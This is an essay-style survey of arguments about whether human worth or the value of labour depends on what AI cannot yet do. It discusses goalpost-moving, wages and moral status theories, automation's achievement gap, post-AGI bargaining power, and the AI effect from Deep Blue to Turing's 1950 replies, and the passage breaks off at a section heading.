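# Human worth, the value of labour, and claims about what AI cannot yet do

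## What the argument says and three meanings of "value"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or proving a theorem. As AI learns to do more of this work, people disagree about what that means for human beings. Some defend the value of people, or of their work, by pointing to something AI cannot do. Others point to everything AI has learned to do and conclude that human labour will end up worth nothing. The dispute involves both moral philosophy, which studies what gives a person moral standing, and labour economics, which studies what determines wages.

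In the essay *You can just say it*, published on noperator.dev in May 2026, the writer Gross describes successively weaker versions of the argument that people should keep certain roles. The first is that AI could never do what those roles require. The second is that people at least do the work better. The third is that the results look alike, but the human one has subtleties of style that AI cannot reproduce. The fourth is that AI can reproduce them, but not every time. The conclusion stays the same in all four versions, while the standard AI must meet rises. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means replacing an agreed test with a harder one after a machine has passed it, without changing the conclusion the test was meant to settle.

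Gross summarizes the series in one sentence, "Humans are valuable if they produce high-quality output," and objects to the "if". The condition makes human value depend on the capability gap, the set of tasks that people do better than the best AI system at a given date. Gross is sure that the gap existed in 2023, thinks it may still exist, and does not know whether it will last. Gross instead proposes dropping the condition and asserting that humans are valuable.

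### Two opposite inferences from one premise

The defence that Gross criticises has a pessimistic twin. Inference A, the reassuring one, runs like this:

1. People are valuable only for what they can do and AI cannot.
2. AI cannot do X.
3. So people keep their value.

Inference B starts from the same place and ends at the opposite one:

1. People are valuable only for what they can do and AI cannot.
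2. AI has gone on to do every X that people have named so far.
3. So AI will do whatever is left as well.
4. So the value of human labour goes to zero.

Hardly anyone states the opening premise, and someone who argues in the reassuring way might deny holding it. Strictly, inference A would work with the weaker premise that anyone who can do something AI cannot do has value. That premise allows that people have value for other reasons too. But someone who thinks people matter anyway has no need to find X, or to replace it when AI learns to do it. The search has a point only if people would lose something without X. (A student choosing a career has an excellent reason to look for X, but that student is asking about pay.) Inference B does need the word "only", because without it AI could master every X and people's value could stay the same.

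The same pair of positions turns up in mathematics. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe one camp that gives human intellect a special status no imitation can reach. They warn that this view may become a "god of the gaps" philosophy, a term from theology for invoking God only to explain what science has not yet explained, which leaves God a smaller role as science advances. The other camp holds that AI will soon supersede every human cognitive ability, making it pointless to discuss the value of human contributions. Klowden and Tao think both views are extreme and offer chess as a counterexample. Engines have beaten every grandmaster for decades, and people stopped treating chess as a measure of intelligence (an instance of the "AI effect"), yet the game still thrives. Chess shows that an activity can survive after machines outperform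 people at it, but it gives little evidence about how many people could earn a living that way.

Pessimists often make inference B by analogy with horses. The economist Brian Albrecht, who rejects the analogy, explains it in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). The argument is that farms stopped needing horses once tractors could do their work, so people should expect the same fate now that AI can do human work. Albrecht finds versions of it among people who build AI, including Elon Musk, who said AI will "replace all jobs". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an early version in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), where he predicted that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero" once sufficiently powerful AI joins the workforce. He was less sure in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the balance between labour and capital changes if it becomes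 hard "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI systems, and that he did not know the remedy.

Altman's claims concern prices. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues against such forecasts and paraphrases the pessimists' conclusion as "our terminal value goes to zero". Terminal value is an investor's term for what an asset will be worth at the end of a forecast. The paraphrase turns a claim about what labour will sell for into a claim about what people are worth. Since the wording comes from an opponent, it is poor evidence that any pessimist would accept it, but it is easy to slip from either claim to the other.

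### Output, price and worth

"Value" has at least three meanings in these arguments. One is the quality of an output, such as whether a translation is accurate or a bridge stands up. Gross divides quality into form and intent, and observes that AI can supply a lot of form for someone who has little intent, such as a person who asks for a resignation letter without having worked out what it should say. A reader who cares about intent may rank two identical letters differently.

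"Value" can also mean the price of labour, which economists measure in two ways. The real wage is the amount of goods an hour of human work buys. The labour share is the fraction of a country's total income paid for human work, and it can fall while wages rise if other income grows faster. Neither figure measures how good the work is, because pay depends on how many other people offer the same service, what employers could use instead, and how much money customers have.

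The third meaning is human worth, a person's moral standing, as distinct from the price of what the person produces. This standing is why it is wrong to treat someone as disposable.

A woman washes, dresses and feeds her father every morning because he has dementia. She has no training, and a professional carer would do the job faster and with less discomfort for him, so the quality of her work is middling. She is paid nothing. A professional nearby does the same work for money, and her pay rises when a new care home opens and competes for staff, although her care has not improved. Nothing in this example raises or lowers either woman's moral standing. The father produces nothing that anybody could grade or buy, yet few people would conclude that he has stopped mattering.

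Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes the same distinction and calls it a mistake to equate human worth with market demand for labour. Ruan argues that care, friendship and parenting can remain deeply valuable when nobody pays for them, and even when machines can imitate part of what they produce. An output's price can also differ from its benefit. For example, a discovery that AI makes might transform many lives and cost almost nothing to copy.

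Even when we distinguish the three meanings of value, a falling wage can harm people. It can leave them unable to pay the rent, though their worth is unchanged. Most households get their claim on what an economy produces through wages, as Ruan points out, and occupations also provide status and routine.

Both inferences shift from one meaning of "value" to another, and each shift needs its own argument. The reassuring inference typically starts with quality (the human poem is better) and ends with worth. The pessimistic one also starts with quality (the machine's poem is now just as good), then moves to price and, in its loosest versions, to worth.

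### Tasks, benchmarks and AGI at the end of 2026

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can check, such as fixing a fault in a program or drafting a contract clause. A job is a set of tasks, usually with some responsibility attached. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people.

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers at METR, an AI safety research nonprofit, first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run an AI system on the tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the expert's time. The system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of four hours therefore means that the system has an even chance of completing work that takes an expert four hours, however long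 the system itself takes.

Such a measurement works only if the collection includes tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it passes, and by 2026 METR was running short of tasks that AI systems failed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR could only estimate that the model's horizon was between 5 and 66 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

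By May, Every (2026) reported, an early version of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert about four hours. The leading models also scored about 85 percent on GDPval, a benchmark that compares them with people on real economic work. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, volunteers and researchers in the Lean community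 had run it through several independent checkers, and they certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the community's blog.

None of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the sense that matters for wages, which is a technology able to do all economically useful work without human input. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines AGI in nearly the same way, and explicitly includes physical work and any new tasks that might arise. Ruan's post-AGI economy requires AI to do only a large share of valuable cognitive work, which could leave plumbers and nurses with work, and Klowden and Tao note that the term has no agreed definition. So whether a prediction about "jobs after AGI" is right can depend on which definition is used.

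### Where each inference is open to dispute

The reassuring inference includes the claim that AI cannot do X. That claim is true or false at a particular date, which speakers tend to leave out. Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that deep mathematical conjectures were still beyond a completely autonomous AI. They also cautioned that any such claim could become outdated, and by the autumn this one had. Researchers can check the record to see how often, and how quickly, claims that AI would "never" do something have failed.

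Even if AI cannot do X, it also does not follow that people's future is secure. If few people will pay for X, AI's inability to do it protects few wages. And people might keep a role even after AI can do X. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) offers three reasons for keeping people involved in work, and only one depends on AI lacking an ability or differing from humans in a useful way. People may need or want to take part even when the AI is capable and the goal is clear. If so, inference A could be a bad argument for a true conclusion.

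The pessimistic inference depends on the historical claim that every X has fallen. People who list examples from memory will recall chess and forget the predictions that still stand. A fair count needs dated forecasts, written before anyone knew the outcome. A machine can also pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to detect.

Even if AI could do every task on the list, it would take several more steps to conclude that human labour is worthless. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists seven ways in which AI can change a job, and the capability gap is only one of them. Another covers work that AI can partly do but that still requires a responsible human because of the law or the consequences of a mistake. On this account, technical feasibility alone does not determine what happens to a job. The report in Every is consistent with this, since it described both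 high scores and an industry with "more work to do than ever". But it drew on people in the AI business and early adopters, who would be busy whether or not this account is right.

Economists disagree most about the last step, from automated jobs to a wage of zero. David George of Andreessen Horowitz, whose essay Fortune (2026) covered in May, accuses the pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work machines take is lost to people. New work has appeared after earlier waves of automation. Epoch AI in effect replies that AGI would do the new work too. Its case for very low wages depends on scarce inputs that investment cannot quickly expand, not on a fixed amount of work. If AI multiplies the supply of labour while such an input stays nearly fixed, each additional hour of work adds less output, and the wage falls with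 it, possibly below what a person needs to live. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will stop short of AGI and partly about which inputs will stay scarce.

Both inferences assume that people are valuable only for what AI cannot do. If "valuable" refers to price, this is an economic claim, and evidence from labour markets can count against it. If it refers to worth, this is a moral claim that no benchmark score could settle, and it has the awkward consequence that people who can do very little, like the father with dementia, have little or no worth.

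## Whether human worth can rest on doing what AI cannot

Taken as a moral claim, the premise behind both inferences makes a person's standing depend on the capability gap. The obvious complaint is that the gap keeps moving. Spelled out, the complaint has five steps:

1. A person's worth depends on there being something that people do better than the best AI system.
2. What people do better changes whenever a company releases a stronger system, and nobody can promise that any of it will last.
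3. So a person's worth changes with new releases, and nobody can promise that it will last.
4. But a person's worth does not change because a company has released a product.
5. So the first claim is false.

This is the instability argument. In an essay on noperator.dev, Gross takes it as far as the third step and calls the dependence dangerous. But a dangerous claim can still be true. A taxi firm's value depends on what its competitors launch, and a pessimist could reply that human worth is fragile in the same way. Step 4 rules out that reply, and it is a moral judgement that no fact about AI could establish.

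To see the case for step 4, suppose a laboratory releases a model on Tuesday that outperforms people at the last task on the list. A man who beats up a shopkeeper on Wednesday wrongs her as much as he would have on Monday, because nothing about her has changed. If the laboratory withdraws the model on Friday because of a security fault, step 1 implies that her worth returns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters, from the moral point of view, for its own sake. A standing that a company can remove and restore by releasing and withdrawing a model fits that definition badly.

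It is also unclear who "people" are in step 1. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao could still write that deep conjectures lay beyond autonomous AI, but only a small number of research mathematicians could do better. Everyone else was already worse at mathematics than the software. If the gap gives worth only to people who can outperform AI, it has never given worth to more than a few experts in each field. If those experts somehow secure worth for the whole species, then everyone else has worth because they belong to the species, regardless of their own abilities.

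### People who never had the ability

A three-week-old baby cannot outperform current AI systems at any task that can be graded. The same is true of many people who are gravely ill, very old or severely disabled. Anyone who bases human worth on outperforming AI therefore has to accept that these people had little or no worth to begin with. This is the coverage objection, and it would hold even if AI stopped improving, because these people never had an advantage to lose.

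Philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago while arguing about animals and abortion. Their version is called the "argument from marginal cases", after humans at the margin of some definition, and many people find the name insulting. For any mental ability that supposedly gives humans a higher standing than animals, such as language, self-consciousness or planning, some humans lack it or have no more of it than a chimpanzee. So at least one of three things must be true: those humans have a lower standing than other people, the chimpanzee has a higher standing than most people think, or the ability is not what gives anyone their standing.

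The answer affects whom scientists may use in medical research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, there is broad agreement that scientists may do painful and often lethal research on primates if it could contribute significantly to human health and they keep harm to a minimum. They may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless that person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative consents. These protections apply even if the person understands the study no better than the animal does, so understanding cannot justify the difference.

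Philosophers dispute whether any human being entirely lacks self-consciousness and practical reason. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume so. Jeff McMahan thinks it very likely, because fetal and infant brains develop gradually and sometimes stop developing early. Both sides admit that abilities are hard to detect in someone who cannot speak. The AI version of the argument does not depend on settling this dispute, because it relies only on the undisputed fact that a baby does not outperform a machine.

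Most philosophers who base moral standing on an ability set a threshold. Anyone with enough of the ability has full standing, and having more makes no difference. John Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close to the edge they lie. But *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the proposed properties come in degrees, so a theory needs a reason for drawing the line at one degree and not another. Basing standing on what AI cannot do makes this problem much worse, because it puts the line at the performance of the best available machine, which nobody chose for a moral reason. The line also rises as machines improve. Babies fall below it first, then adults of ordinary talent and, if progress continues, everyone.

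If babies count because of what they will become, the potential that matters here is the potential to outperform the AI systems of the 2040s, and nobody knows whether a baby born this year has that. Johar makes a more careful argument from potential in *The Value of Being Human*, objecting to treating a person as a fixed bundle of functions that can be listed and compared with a machine's. Writing, printing and digital networks each changed what people could do, so nobody can specify future human capacities in advance, and a society that rewards people for today's measurable skills may stunt abilities that have not yet appeared.

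That is a good reason for schools and employers to be careful about what they measure. But using it as a ground for worth would make worth depend on what people might later do that AI cannot, rather than on what they can do now that AI cannot. Johar uses a financial term for the point, warning against "mispricing" people's long-term contribution. A man in the last year of dementia has no undiscovered contribution of this kind. AI systems also acquire abilities that nobody listed in advance.

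Defenders of animal research have attacked the argument from marginal cases by rejecting "moral individualism", the idea that the right way to treat a being depends only on that being's own characteristics. According to Speaking of Research's *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument* (2012), nobody minds a child kicking a rock, but most people would object to the child kicking a dead cat for fun. The dead cat feels no more than the rock does, so other people's distress must count as well. It would also be impractical to assess the mental abilities of every child who crosses the road.

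Both points are reasons to protect babies and disabled people, but they do not show that those people matter in themselves. A rule that protects a baby because her parents would grieve, or because exceptions would be hard to police, protects her for the sake of others. If babies matter for some reason unrelated to ability, the same reason can apply to adults, and the gap between human and AI abilities is no longer needed to explain why adults matter.

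### A gap that never closes

Perhaps some differences between humans and AI are permanent. AI may come to write better sonnets than any poet, but it is not conscious, has no body and will not die. Leo XIV (2026) lists many such differences in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on church teaching). He writes that AI systems have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, do not know from within what love, work or friendship mean, and have no moral conscience. One paragraph earlier, he warns that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date.

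Some of the things AI is said to lack are weaker grounds for human worth than others. Giving AI a body is partly an engineering problem, and robots already have bodies of a sort. Mortality is a strange basis for worth, since mayflies die too, and people would not matter less if a drug stopped them ageing. Consciousness is the serious candidate, but nobody knows whether AI will always lack it. Ruan does not assume that current systems are conscious, but accepts that credible evidence of artificial sentience would require revising whose flourishing counts.

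Even if AI never becomes conscious, that does not look like a gap in what people can *do*. Feeling pain is not a task, and it has no result that anyone could check. To treat consciousness as an advantage at a task, its defender has to pick something like comforting a widow. If consciousness makes a detectable difference to how well someone comforts her, the claim is about output, and a later model may match it. (Leo XIV himself allows that artificial imitations of empathy and friendship can be "genuinely helpful".) If it makes no detectable difference, consciousness may still matter enormously, but not because it lets people do something that AI cannot.

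The second option is much better, and it makes the comparison with machines irrelevant. A toothache is bad for the person who has it whether or not a machine could have one, so proof that some AI system suffers would not make anyone's toothache matter less.

A few tasks stay human by definition because they are defined partly by who does them. No machine can attend a girl's wedding as her grandfather, or forgive an insult on behalf of the man who received it. But the girl wants her grandfather there because she already cares about him, so his ability to attend cannot be what makes him matter. Whether customers will pay more for things made by people is a separate question about prices.

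### Grounds that make no comparison with machines

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. Whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever is above all price has no equivalent and has dignity. Kant held that skill and diligence at work have a price, as do wit and lively imagination, which people value because they enjoy them. Creativity and humour, which people often cite as human advantages over AI, are therefore replaceable on his account. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. On this view, a program that does a clerk's job at lower cost is an equivalent for the clerk's work, but no improvement to the program could make it an equivalent for the clerk.

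Kant based human worth on the capacity for moral reasoning, which also leaves some people out. Babies cannot reason about morality, and some disabled people never will. Kant left out animals as well, and opposed cruelty to them because it might teach people to be cruel to one another. Protecting babies on those terms would again mean protecting them for the sake of others. Kantians have better replies. One is to count everyone who belongs to a kind of being that can typically reason, but then worth depends on the kind and not on the individual's own reason. Another is to count anyone who has the beginnings of the capacity, which may include some animals. Kant's theory covers rational beings in general, so a machine that truly reasoned about right and wrong might also qualify, and including it would not exclude anyone else.

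Leo XIV holds that dignity comes from God. Paragraph 50 of the encyclical recalls the biblical teaching that God created men and women in his own image. It describes dignity as a gift that does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth, position, or even right or wrong choices. In the next paragraph, he calls the idea that everyone must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious" because it ends by attributing more value to people who are more efficient. This view rejects step 1 of the instability argument outright, and it does not depend on the state of AI.

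Leo XIV's paragraphs on work can seem to imply that dignity comes from working, which would mean that unemployed people have less of it. He writes that work "expresses and enhances the dignity of our lives". He thinks financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies but cannot be the only response, and he wants access to work for everyone to be a high priority of public policy. The answer is in paragraph 52, where he separates four senses of dignity. Moral dignity concerns how a person acts, social dignity concerns a person's living conditions and the respect others show them, and existential dignity concerns how a person sees their own worth. These three can rise and fall, but ontological dignity belongs to every human being simply for existing, and nothing can reduce it. Losing a job can damage someone's living conditions and sense of worth without reducing their ontological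 dignity, so a government has strong reasons to care about jobs even if human worth does not depend on having one.

The main objection is that someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept any of this. Leo XIV replies, following Pope Francis, that people can use reason to find values that hold for everyone by examining human nature, and he praises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as one of the highest expressions of human conscience. But an argument from human nature must identify which feature gives people worth, which again raises the question of who has that feature. The theological version avoids this question because God's love need not depend on any feature. It also extends worth further than many people will accept, since Leo XIV holds that the right to life begins at conception.

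On a similar secular view, a person matters as a member of the human community, much as a child belongs to a family before she can do anything for it. Babies, disabled people and the father with dementia all count from the start. One objection is that relationships give reasons only to the people in them. A mother, for example, owes her son things that a stranger does not. But moral status is supposed to give reasons to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. A defender can answer that all human beings share the relationship of being human, which gives reasons to strangers but still not to the Martian.

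The philosopher Peter Singer objects to any view that favours a being because of its species. He regards this as a prejudice, usually called speciesism, like favouring someone because of their race or sex. Each treats a biological category as if it were a morally relevant difference.

The philosophers Curtis and Vehmas adapt an argument from G. E. Moore, who claimed to be more certain that he had two hands than of any argument against the existence of the external world. They are more confident that all human beings are equal, and superior to other animals, than they are in any argument to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer gives such convictions no presumptive weight, while McMahan holds only that they are open to scrutiny when they conflict with other firm beliefs. The historical record is a reason for at least McMahan's caution, since people have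 routinely denied full standing to foreigners, women and racial minorities, presumably with complete confidence. Because those convictions excluded others, they give us more reason to distrust the claim that humans are superior to animals than the claim that all humans are equal.

Gross's advice, "You can just say it", attracts the same suspicion, since "Humans are valuable" looks like bare assertion. Gross cites the book of Genesis and paragraph 50 of the encyclical in a footnote, which gives a reason to readers who accept those sources. Other readers get a starting point without an argument, but every moral theory has such a starting point, and "suffering is bad" is no easier to prove. The charge of speciesism also applies less widely than it seems to, because "Humans are valuable" does not imply that *only* humans are valuable. The statement is still enough to reject the premise behind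 both inferences, and someone who makes it can leave the standing of animals open.

Singer's own approach starts from sentience, which *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (Jones, 2022) defines as the capacity for conscious experiences with an attractive or aversive quality, such as pleasure, pain and fear. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that interest counts according to its strength, whoever has it. This includes babies and the father with dementia, who can still feel cold water and be frightened. A being can have a claim on others without being able to do anything for them or owing them anything, so what AI can do is irrelevant to that claim.

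Basing moral status on sentience gives people no special place. Gruen (2003), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, reports that a growing number of philosophers think the differences between humans and animals do not justify denying animals moral consideration. The theory also excludes humans who have permanently lost consciousness. And since interests vary in strength, it does not obviously make everyone equal. Those who accept the theory mostly accept these results, but they point out that equal consideration does not require identical treatment. Singer and McMahan both hold, for different reasons, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals, so a rescuer should save a person before a rabbit. The hard comparison is between an animal and a human with similar mental abilities, which is where the argument from marginal cases began.

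If an AI system became sentient, it would count too. Nobody's pain would matter less, but the same resources would have to meet more claims, and a company might be able to run a very large number of copies. On a theory that adds up interests, people could lose out because of what the systems felt, regardless of how well they worked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey finds that no existing theory fully succeeds in giving full moral status to babies and cognitively impaired people without also giving it to most animals. Philosophers are much surer that babies matter than they are about why. That uncertainty does not support basing human worth on what AI cannot do, because that standard excludes babies.

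### What a person can lose without losing worth

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. He announced his retirement on 27 November 2019 and told reporters that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one player. Nobody would say that Lee's moral standing had fallen, but he had plainly lost something.

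Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, take the loss to be one of achievement, and argue that many workers face it. They use four considerations to judge how great an achievement is:

- how valuable the result is
- whether the person contributed to it significantly and not merely by luck
- what the person gave up for it in effort, time or training
- whether the person acted voluntarily

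A lottery winner has not achieved her wealth, because buying the ticket was a cause of it only by luck.

If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses the achievement too. Danaher and Nyholm focus on people who keep their jobs and work alongside the machine. Some maintain it, which is necessary work, but the machine makes the product. Others follow its instructions, like a warehouse worker who walks the route an algorithm planned and does not dare to improve on it. Their results are worth less, they put their effort into less valuable things, and their work is less closely linked to the final product. Supervisors who design the product and leave machines to build it keep the most achievement, but there are few such jobs. Even AlphaGo's designers could not claim its moves as their own, since the program had learned strategies that surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm call the resulting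 loss an "achievement gap", by analogy with the "responsibility gaps" that arise when a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

A ride-hailing driver might object that the app has made the job harder, which by the third consideration should make it a greater achievement. Danaher and Nyholm answer that not all hardship counts, and that longer hours at lower pay are a sign that the work has become worse. Their argument depends heavily on comparing the job with a more creative one the worker might otherwise have had, so it is less convincing for someone whose previous job was already repetitive.

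Others have disputed how much the argument establishes. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the argument's weak thesis, that automation may open achievement gaps, from its strong thesis, that automation may bring an on-balance loss of possibilities. The examples of warehouse workers and drivers support the weak thesis, but supporting the strong one would also require counting the achievements that automation makes possible. Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens meaningful work but thinks that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities.

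Lee's case fits the theory less well than its place at the opening of the paper suggests. None of the four considerations concerns whether a machine can do better. His 18 titles took skill and years of training, and he pursued them voluntarily. AlphaGo changed none of that, but he lost the chance to be the best there is. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, an essay from Of Bugs and Men, quotes Lee telling an interviewer in 2024, "I could no longer enjoy the game." It goes on to discuss the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a complex shared activity with its own standards of excellence. Farming and chess are practices in this sense, while planting turnips and playing tic-tac-toe are not. A practice has "internal goods", satisfactions that people can get only by taking part in it and trying to meet its standards. Go still offers these to anyone who plays.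 They were not enough for Lee, but other players evidently differ, since people still play chess even though machines can beat the best of them.

Paid work is different because the employer decides who does the task. An amateur can keep playing Go for pleasure. An illustrator whose employer switches to generated images can still draw at the weekend, but she loses the working hours in which she got good at it, and perhaps the colleagues who could recognise her skill. For this reason, Ruan separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued roles, and lists what else a job provides, including skills, social connection and a sense of contributing. A society would have to replace each of these separately. Danaher and Nyholm first suggest making more of the other good things about work, such as autonomy and camaraderie. They doubt that this is enough, because it may seem hollow to someone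 whose contribution has shrunk to stapling paper, and a heavily automated workplace may have few colleagues left.

### Who would have to respect it

Ruan also lists bargaining power, and losing it could be more dangerous than losing achievement. The writer L Rudolf L makes this case in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about AI that can replace human labour. L Rudolf L assumes that people have worth and asks why anyone with power would continue to respect it.

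The argument starts with why states became kinder to their citizens. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, and countries became rich enough to help the poor. But L Rudolf L thinks people underrate a third cause, that powerful states have needed their people since the industrial revolution. A state could compete better with its rivals if it educated its workers, let them prosper and gave them enough freedom to invent things. Workers could also strike, and part of the army could threaten a coup.

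AI that does almost all paid work would remove that third cause. A state could then strengthen itself by spending on data centres instead of schools, and strikes would have little effect. Adam Smith observed that the butcher sells us our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. In L Rudolf L's scenario, most people would have nothing to offer in exchange and would depend on benevolence. Feudal lords at least had a reason to keep their peasants alive, but a state would have little reason even to exploit people whose labour was not economically useful. A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would prevent starvation, but the state could later reduce it, and recipients would have little power to resist.

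Many readers missed the essay's main point. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* treats it as a forecast that today's wealth inequality will last for ever, because nobody will be able to work their way up and everyone's savings will grow at the same rate. L Rudolf L has since replied that the essay was mainly about the position of human beings as a whole, and that inequality between people and whether to save money were side issues. The argument later became part of a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025).

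The most common objection from readers on the forum LessWrong is that if AI makes an economy rich enough, even a tiny share of the output would keep everyone comfortable. L Rudolf L agrees, provided that humans stay in control and that culture, politics and incentives continue to oppose arbitrary despotism. Those conditions are disputed, so the objection answers the worry about poverty better than the worry about power. Another reader points out that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the Gilded Age all believed they had built something permanent, and technology overturned them all. This is a fair reason to doubt that any particular elite would last, but it gives much less reason to expect that its successor would need ordinary people.

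Some evidence comes from countries that live on oil or minerals, where governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. One LessWrong reader notes that such countries typically offer a poor quality of life and few rights. L Rudolf L's best case is a richer and more unequal version of Norway, which has oil and treats its citizens well. These examples suggest that people are at risk when their government needs them less, but that institutions can limit the risk. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs soldiers, officials and engineers.

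People who cannot work are partial evidence against the argument. Many countries protect babies, pensioners and severely disabled people, who have no labour to withhold, so a person can have secure rights without economic leverage. But that protection comes from relatives, voters and taxpayers who do have leverage, and in L Rudolf L's scenario nearly everyone loses that leverage at once.

People who can vote would still have their votes, and the essay calls democracy the best thing in people's favour, while noting that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Ownership could be another source of leverage. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify proposals for sharing the gains if AGI takes many people's jobs or sharply raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For the bargaining-power objection, it matters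 a great deal whether such a scheme pays people an allowance or gives them a stake they control, because a government can cut an allowance more easily than it can take back property. Leo XIV makes a related point, writing that where work is shrinking, societies must rethink its connection to citizenship so that people without jobs can still take part.

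## Changing the test after a machine passes it

If human worth does not depend on being more capable than machines, people can admit that a machine has some ability without conceding anything about themselves. Many have instead stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency called the AI effect.

Chess is the standard example. For decades people took strong play as a mark of intelligence. Then in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People knew that it examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned. Critics called this brute force, and people stopped counting the win as evidence of thought. They named other abilities that would show real intelligence, such as playing Go or holding a conversation. In this cycle, people name an ability, a machine shows it, they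 learn how the machine does it and call it "just computation", and then they name another ability.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation. This fails as a rule for judging machines, because engineers can describe how they built any program, so no program could ever qualify as intelligent. The rule would also disqualify people, yet a woman would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists explained how she recognises her brother's face. The rule looks even odder when applied to today's language models, which people dismiss as "just predicting the next word" although researchers understand only part of what goes on inside them.

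In *Machines Who Think* (second edition, 2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck similarly observed that critics greeted each success by denying that it was thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" inside the field. Once an AI program works, its users absorb it into their own business, and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. This can happen without anyone feeling threatened. Software that reads printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and now comes with scanners.

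Brooks's version is about what people count as intelligence and McCorduck's paradox is about what they call AI, and the two have different consequences. A remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler circulates in both forms. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler said that his own word had been "intelligence". If only the label changes, the main harm is an inaccurate record of the field's achievements, because someone who counts only what people still call AI will leave out most of them.

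### Turing's reply in 1950

Alan Turing encountered this cycle when machines could still do little. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed the test now named after him, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also answered objections to it, including a group he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who use these arguments grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

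Turing noticed that people who said a machine could never do some particular thing seldom gave a reason, and he guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines in general must be like that. Turing thought this was bad induction from an unrepresentative sample, and he attributed many of the limitations to the tiny storage capacity of those machines.

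Turing also answered some specific claims about what machines could never do. He thought the claim that they cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. A machine may have a mechanical fault, but it may also draw a false conclusion while working perfectly. In his test, a machine would have to get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, since no human is as accurate as a machine. He thought it might be possible to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but idiotic to do so. This inability mattered, in his view, because it made friendship between people and machines harder.

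Turing suspected that many of these objections were really about consciousness. He observed, half a century before Brooks did, that listeners are unimpressed when someone explains how a machine could do X, because any mechanical method strikes them as "really rather base".

Turing's reply removes one bad reason for saying that machines will never do X. It gives no reason to think they will do any particular X, and Turing did not claim that it did. His complaint about induction also counts against the pessimistic inference from the Xs that machines have already done. Those Xs are a biased sample too, because engineers presumably reached the easier ones first.

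### What people do when they read about AI

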